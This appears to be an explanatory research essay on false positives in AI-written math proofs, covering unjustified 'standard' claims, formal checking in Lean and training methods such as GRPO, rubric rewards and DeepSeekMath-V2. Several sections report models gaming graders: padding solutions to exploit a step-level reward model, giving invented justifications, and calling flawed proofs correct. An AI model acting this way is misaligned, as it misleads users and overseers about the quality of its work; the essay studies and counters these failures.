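In a problem from the 2022 IMO, the numbers from 1 to n² fill the cells of an n × n board. An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than those of all its neighbours, and each step moves to a neighbour with a larger number. The starting cell alone also counts as a path. The task is to find the smallest number of uphill paths a board can have.

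GPT-5.5 proves that there are at least 2n(n − 1) + 1 paths. The board has 2n(n − 1) pairs of neighbouring cells, each pair is the last step of at least one path, and the cell containing 1 is a path by itself. To show that some board has exactly this many paths, the proof needs a set of cells, no two of them neighbours, whose deletion leaves a tree (a connected network without loops). According to the model's solution, a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" achieves this by deleting one cell from each 2 × 2 square.

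Taken literally, that recipe is impossible for every n from 4 upwards. Suppose it deletes i interior cells, e cells on the edges and c corner cells. An interior cell lies in four of the 2 × 2 squares, an edge cell in two and a corner cell in one. There are (n − 1)² squares, so

4i + 2e + c = (n − 1)²

A tree has one fewer connection than it has cells. Counting the cells and connections that remain gives

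3i + 2e + c = (n − 1)²

Subtracting one equation from the other gives i = 0. But when n is at least 4, some of the squares contain only interior cells, and the recipe has to delete one of those cells. A pattern that works must take two diagonally opposite cells from some squares, so the word "standard" hid the remaining difficulty of the problem.

The judge model gave 6 points to this proof by GPT-5.5. For half of the problems in ComBench, a model also has to write out an explicit example, which a program checks. GPT-5.5's example failed the check, so its score dropped from 6 to 1 under the scoring rules.

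### Research problems and "fundamental results"

Claims of this kind are harder to catch in research mathematics, where fewer readers know what is standard. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems from their own research and experts grade the proofs. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems in the June 2026 round. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which lets the same model query other models when it is stuck, solved six or seven.

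The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch. Some proofs were borderline, so the scores are ranges. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) similarly instructs a checking model to report a gap only if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, June 2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three questions from First Proof's first round. All eight were wrong or incomplete, and each relied on a claim that it stated without justification, an error the paper calls premise smuggling.

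One question asks whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning they agree on which events have probability zero. The model's proof starts from the claim that one of them is equivalent to a simpler measure, and describes this as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions, the case in question. The rest of the proof follows correctly from it and reaches the wrong answer.

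Checking references would not have exposed this, because the proof gives none for the claim. The audit found no confirmed fabrications among the 22 citations in the eight proofs, though six needed further checking. A tool that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and passed the sentences containing them to a judge model found smuggled premises in only four of the proofs. In the other four, the proof-writing model used no such phrase but applied a real theorem or formula where it doesn't hold, which is a logical error under Wang and colleagues' definitions.

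The study supports only a narrow conclusion about current models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already old and fairly weak by then, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose questions on which earlier models had invented citations or introduced premises without acknowledging them. Unsupported claims probably remain the typical fault in proofs that look complete, as GPT-5.5's zig-zag pattern suggests. Across all failed proofs, the bigger problem appears to be that models don't find the main idea.

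### What a proof checker rules out

A formal proof checker such as Lean removes the need to decide which gaps are acceptable. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and theorems that already have formal proofs. An author who calls a result standard has to cite its formal proof or supply one. A proof that passes has no skipped steps, missing cases, invented theorems or miscalculations, as long as it adds no axioms of its own and leaves no placeholders.

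In 2025 this certainty came with a much lower success rate. *The Open Proof Corpus* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, while the best formal model in the comparison solved less than 19%.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, in the problem about the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1, a careless translation might state only that the sum reaches 17 for some permitted quadratic. The example 8x² − 8x + 1 proves that statement, so Lean would accept the proof. A faithful translation must also state that no permitted quadratic gives a larger sum.

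One safeguard is to compare two translations by proving in Lean that each implies the other. But any two true statements imply each other, so a model could ignore the first and just prove the second. The audit in *SemantEq* (2026) therefore rejects an implication if its proof never uses the hypothesis. Passing the audit still shows only that the two translations agree, and both could misstate the original problem in the same way.

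People therefore still need to read the statement and its definitions. In November 2026, an AI system found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain tasks. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

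Formal checking also finds errors in proofs that mathematicians have long accepted. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished in 24 days. The project uncovered mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

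## How choosing and training on right answers affects the errors

Developers also use the final-answer check to choose among solutions and to train models, so it can affect how often later solutions contain errors. Training on right answers probably makes models' reasoning sounder on average, even though some solutions reach the right answer by luck. Grading the reasoning as well seems to help more, although a model can learn to exploit a poor grader.

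### Drawing many solutions

Drawing more solutions to each problem gives a model more chances to find a sound one, but it doesn't eliminate false positives. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy by final answer with accuracy as judged by people for several ways of choosing a solution, including best-of-N, a vote among final answers weighted by reward-model scores, and two searches in which a reward model guides the solution step by step. Both generally rose as more solutions were drawn, but the gap between them persisted.

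False positives affect pass@N even more, because a single right answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to each of two problems. For the first problem, five solutions are sound and three have wrong answers. For the second, seven have wrong answers and one misapplies a theorem but still gets the right answer. One of the six right answers (17%) is a false positive. But pass@8 counts both problems as solved, and one of the two (50%) has no sound solution.

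Under best-of-8, a good reward model would select a sound solution to the first problem. For the second, it might well select one of the seven wrong answers over the solution that reached the right answer by luck. The score would then be 50%, with no false positives.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved AIME problems. Pass@N was far above best-of-N when a program checked the final answers, but the difference was smaller when people checked the reasoning. Researchers often treat pass@N as the score a perfect reward model could reach by choosing the best solution each time, but this limit is considerably lower if the reasoning in the chosen solutions must also be sound.

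A grader that checks the working can pick correct answers more often than a majority vote does. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 40,000 expert-annotated solutions to find the first error in a condensed version of a solution. They tested it on eight solutions to each 2025 AIME problem by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was right in 55.9% of single attempts. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 63.8%, and taking the solution that the grader rated highest raised it to 66.6%. At least one of the eight solutions had the right answer for 76.7% of the problems (pass@8). All these scores measure only final answers, so they do not show how many of the chosen solutions were sound.

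### False positives in training data

Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions that another model has written, after a program discards those with wrong final answers. The new model learns to predict all the text in the remaining solutions, so it learns to imitate any invalid steps along with the valid ones.

The share of false positives in such data depends partly on how many solutions developers keep for each problem. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at an easy problem and 1,000 at a hard one, and 2% of its unsound attempts end in the right answer:

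| Problem | Sound solutions | Lucky solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 4 |
| Hard | 10 | 20 |

If the developers keep every right answer, about 3% of the data are false positives, but nearly all the data come from the easy problem. If they keep ten solutions to each problem to balance the data, about a third are false positives, because two-thirds of the right answers to the hard problem are lucky.

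Wu and colleagues estimated the share of flawed solutions in a public collection generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528. The collection's makers had filtered it only by final answer. Wu and colleagues ran their grader eight times on each of 674,000 mathematical entries, and it flagged an error at least six times for 53,700 of them. Experts read 50 of these and confirmed a problem in 44, which suggests that about 7.0% of the whole collection is flawed. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out flawed entries that the grader flagged fewer than six times. The estimate is still far below the roughly 42% in the OpenMathReasoning sample, but that sample consisted of olympiad problems, and people read every solution.

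Of the 44 confirmed cases, 24 contained errors in the logical process, 10 changed the problem, 9 added false conditions, and one was not a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues would also count the 9 cases with added conditions as logical errors, which brings the total to 33 of the 44 (75%). Some of the 24 may be skipped steps, which have no category of their own.

It is less clear how much these flaws harm the models trained on them. Wang and colleagues warn that models which repeatedly train on their own right answers may mostly learn the answers instead of how to solve the problems. Guo and colleagues fear that each generation of models could pass its errors to the next. Neither group tested its concern by training a model on cleaned data.

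Ye and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each problem and trained it only on solutions with right answers. When a reward model that grades steps chose at most four of the eight for training, the average test score was 39.3, compared with 37.8 for the ordinary version with eight solutions. Better working in the training data therefore seems to help, but the gain in final-answer accuracy was small.

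### How an outcome reward treats a lucky solution

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, including the failures. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows when the reward depends only on the final answer:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
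3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. Training makes the text of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group of eight solutions contains two sound ones, one that reaches the right answer through faulty working, and five with wrong answers. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or 1.29, and each wrong answer gets −0.77. The faulty solution with the right answer therefore gets the same advantage as the sound ones. If one of the five wrong solutions is correct until a slip in the last line, it gets the same −0.77 as the other four.

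Ye and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let s again be the chance that an attempt is sound, and g the chance that an unsound attempt ends in the right answer:

average reward = s + (1 − s)g

A model can raise its reward by reasoning better, which increases s, or by guessing better, which increases g. If s is 1% and g is 2%, one more percentage point of s raises the reward by 0.98 points, and one more point of g raises it by 0.99. If s is 80%, one more point of g raises it by only 0.2. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest on the problems that are hardest for the model.

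### Why outcome rewards may still improve reasoning

An outcome reward can favour sound reasoning on average even though it rewards some lucky solutions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved this for a simplified version of GRPO with large groups. They assume that sound solutions reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. If a is the chance that a sound solution does so and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are:

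sound solutions: (1 − s)(a − g) ÷ σ
unsound solutions: −s(a − g) ÷ σ

The average advantage is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones whenever a is greater than g. In the group of eight, the two sound solutions each have an advantage of 1.29. The six unsound ones average −0.43, because five of them have wrong answers. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning overall, even though it rewards the one unsound solution with a right answer.

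Training can still reinforce some bad habits because, by the same calculation, it reinforces any approach to a problem that succeeds more often than the model's average attempt. For example, a model might always assume that an expression is largest when its variables are equal. On problems where this is true, the assumption gives the right answer nearly every time, so the model gets a high reward without proving anything. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that outcome rewards could reinforce such biases.

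Wen and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-32B and a version that other researchers had trained with an outcome reward. On ordinary pass@N, the original model caught up with the trained one as N grew. They then counted a problem as solved only if at least one solution had both the right answer and sound reasoning. On this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every N up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the original model's training data was collected. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH500 and the 2023 AMC, and it had none on a set that includes many physics problems.

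An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, and people checked only some of its verdicts. Even occasional errors matter when a model writes many solutions to each problem. If 20 solutions reach the right answer by luck and the judge has a 5% chance of accepting each, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by having each solution judged several times, and the trained model still scored well when a solution counted only if every verdict was favourable.

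When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. On hard training problems, however, it rose more slowly than the share of answers that were right. On easy problems, nearly all the answers were right after 180 steps of training, but a substantial fraction of the solutions were still flawed. This is probably because, in GRPO, all the advantages are zero once every solution in a group has the right answer, so training gives no signal for improving the reasoning on that problem.

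Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that outcome rewards improve reasoning. Anthropic's Claude judged 26% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions with right answers to be flawed before training with an outcome reward, and 8% after. The fall is large, but its size is uncertain because the two figures come from different samples.

### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution, based on a ten-point rubric (a marking scheme) that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each training problem. Gemini's instructions included a sample rubric for proving that a quadrilateral is a square, with 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion.

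Each rubric had to accept any valid method, describe actions a grader could observe, and avoid vague terms such as "rigor" and "clear thinking". The rubrics also had to target the kinds of false positive the researchers had found earlier, for example by requiring solutions to check the conditions for an operation or to prove a general rule instead of testing a few cases. The team sampled 10,000 problems and dropped about a tenth of them because Gemini's answer was wrong.

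Next, Gemini used these rubrics to score solutions from 0 to 10. People checked 1,320 of the scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low. The team then built the reward model by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict Gemini's score from the problem, the rubric and the solution.

Finally, they trained another copy of the Qwen3 model to solve problems, using the reward model's score divided by 10 as the reward. A lucky solution that scores 3 gets a reward of 0.3, while a sound one that scores 10 gets 1. For comparison, they trained a third copy the same way but with an outcome reward.

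The rubric-trained model did much better on the 2024 AIME when it had many attempts:

| Measure, with 1,024 attempts | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer at least once | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer with reasoning that Gemini accepts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 31.2 | 21.3 |

The second row corresponds to a rise from 8 problems to about 19 on a test of 30. Miracle steps, where a correct result follows working that does not lead to it, fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Harmless mistakes rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the rubric-trained model's more detailed solutions.

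The problem about a point that moves through six rounds of reflections and shifts illustrates the change. The outcome-trained model undid only two rounds and got the right answer by coincidence. The rubric-trained model derived a formula for one round, proved that two rounds return every point to its starting position, and concluded that six rounds do too. Its only slip was in an unnecessary final check.

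### How far the rubric results can be trusted

In this experiment, Gemini wrote the rubrics, produced the scores used to train the reward model, and then determined which solutions counted as "verified". A model trained with that reward might therefore score well with Gemini without reasoning much better.

Gemini's verdicts matched the human annotators' on about 88% of solutions from each model, with no obvious bias toward the rubric-trained one. Gemini wrongly accepted 8 of the outcome-trained model's 152 flawed solutions and only 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153. With many attempts, such errors would tend to inflate the outcome-trained model's score, so they are unlikely to explain the rubric-trained model's lead.

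But the human verdicts also show a much smaller improvement in the false-positive rate. The annotators read solutions with right answers from both models, each of which had written four solutions per problem:

| Verdict on right answers | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound | 152 | 153 |
| False-positive rate | 38% | 33% |

The rubric-trained model wrote 21% more sound solutions, mostly because it got more answers right. Its false-positive rate also fell, but the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. The annotators counted harmless mistakes as well as serious ones, so serious errors may have fallen further than the false-positive rate did.

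The 71% fall in miracle steps is less certain than it looks. Gemini counted the miracle steps, and Mang and colleagues left out solutions that it had given a perfect rubric score. Rubric training is meant to produce such solutions, so leaving them out probably removed more errors from the rubric-trained model's count than from the other model's. Even among solutions that the reward model gave full marks, 17.6% were false positives.

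It is also unclear whether the rubrics or Gemini's mathematical ability produced the gains. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this but say that having Gemini grade each step directly would take about 200 calls per problem. They could test this with fewer calls by having Gemini give each solution one overall score without a rubric, then training the same reward model on those scores. This would take about as many calls as the scoring they had already done.

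### Rewards that teach a model to look rigorous

Another remedy is to reward individual steps, but this requires labelling enough of them as right or wrong. Human labels are expensive, so developers often still rely on final answers. They have a model continue a solution several times from a given step and mark the step as right if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe how steps can be mislabelled when they are judged by whether the model goes on to reach the right answer. A step containing 7 × 8 = 54 gets a good label if a continuation corrects it to 56, and a correct step gets a bad label if the model fails to finish the problem. In their tests, a 32-billion-parameter general model produced worse labels than a 1.5-billion-parameter math-specialised one, perhaps because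 it corrected more of the wrong steps.

Xie and colleagues used another model to detect such corrections and discount them, then trained a reward model in several rounds, each time replacing labels that differed sharply from its own predictions. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.4, compared with 30.4 for a reward model trained on the original labels. When used to choose among eight solutions, the model trained on the original labels got 71.5% of final answers right, which was worse than generating a single solution by always taking the most likely next token (72.7%). The model trained on the revised labels got 75.9% right, about the same as a simple majority vote (75.8%).

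Flaws like these become more serious in training, because a model can learn to exploit them. Ye and colleagues added the average score of a solution's steps to the outcome reward. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions, because adding steps that the reward model scored highly raised the average. With this combined reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.3% accuracy on five problem sets, compared with 49.9% with the outcome reward alone. A small Llama model averaged 15.7%, compared with 23.6%.

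In September 2025, Ye and colleagues proposed using the step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. The model writes extra solutions to each problem, and a program sorts them by final answer. Among those with right answers, it keeps the ones with the best step scores. It also discards any with only one step or too many. The kept solutions then receive an ordinary outcome reward, so a model gains nothing directly by adding steps. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to 51.7%.

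The filter is useful but far from precise. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that random discarding would have removed. This would reduce the share of right answers that are flawed from 26% to about 18%. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of right answers, compared with 8% after training with the outcome reward alone.

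A model may write longer solutions without exploiting its grader. Mang and colleagues argue that their rubric-trained model, which also wrote more, was not padding its solutions, since longer ones were less likely to be verified as correct. This is weak evidence, because harder problems usually need longer solutions and also produce more errors. The additional solutions that humans judged sound are better evidence that the model had learned more than a convincing style.

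### Training on proofs that the model checks

The company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and look for faults in them, as described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025). DeepSeek began with a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and scores it. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with fatal errors or serious gaps. A proof that relies on a cited result can get full marks only if it also proves that result, which discourages invented theorems and appeals to "standard" facts.

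Experts scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. But it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team used those grades to train a second grader, which checks whether each reported fault exists and justifies the score. With this grader included in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

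The proof-writing model had a similar weakness. When it had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honest assessments as well as good proofs:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. If the self-analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

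| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot solve a problem therefore gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success. It can get an even higher reward by finding and fixing an error before it answers.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. A proof got a low score if enough of the analyses that gave it that score passed these checks, and full marks if no analysis found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. The verifier and the proof-writing model could therefore have come to miss the same errors, although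 the team found that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgements.

Experts also graded the final model's best proofs, which is a more independent check. For each contest problem, the model started with 64 proofs, examined each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

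These results show that the training can produce rigorous proofs, not merely ones that satisfy the verifier. But Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model with an outcome reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding the reasoning. It is also unclear whether logical errors fell more than skipped steps, because they did not count the remaining errors by type.
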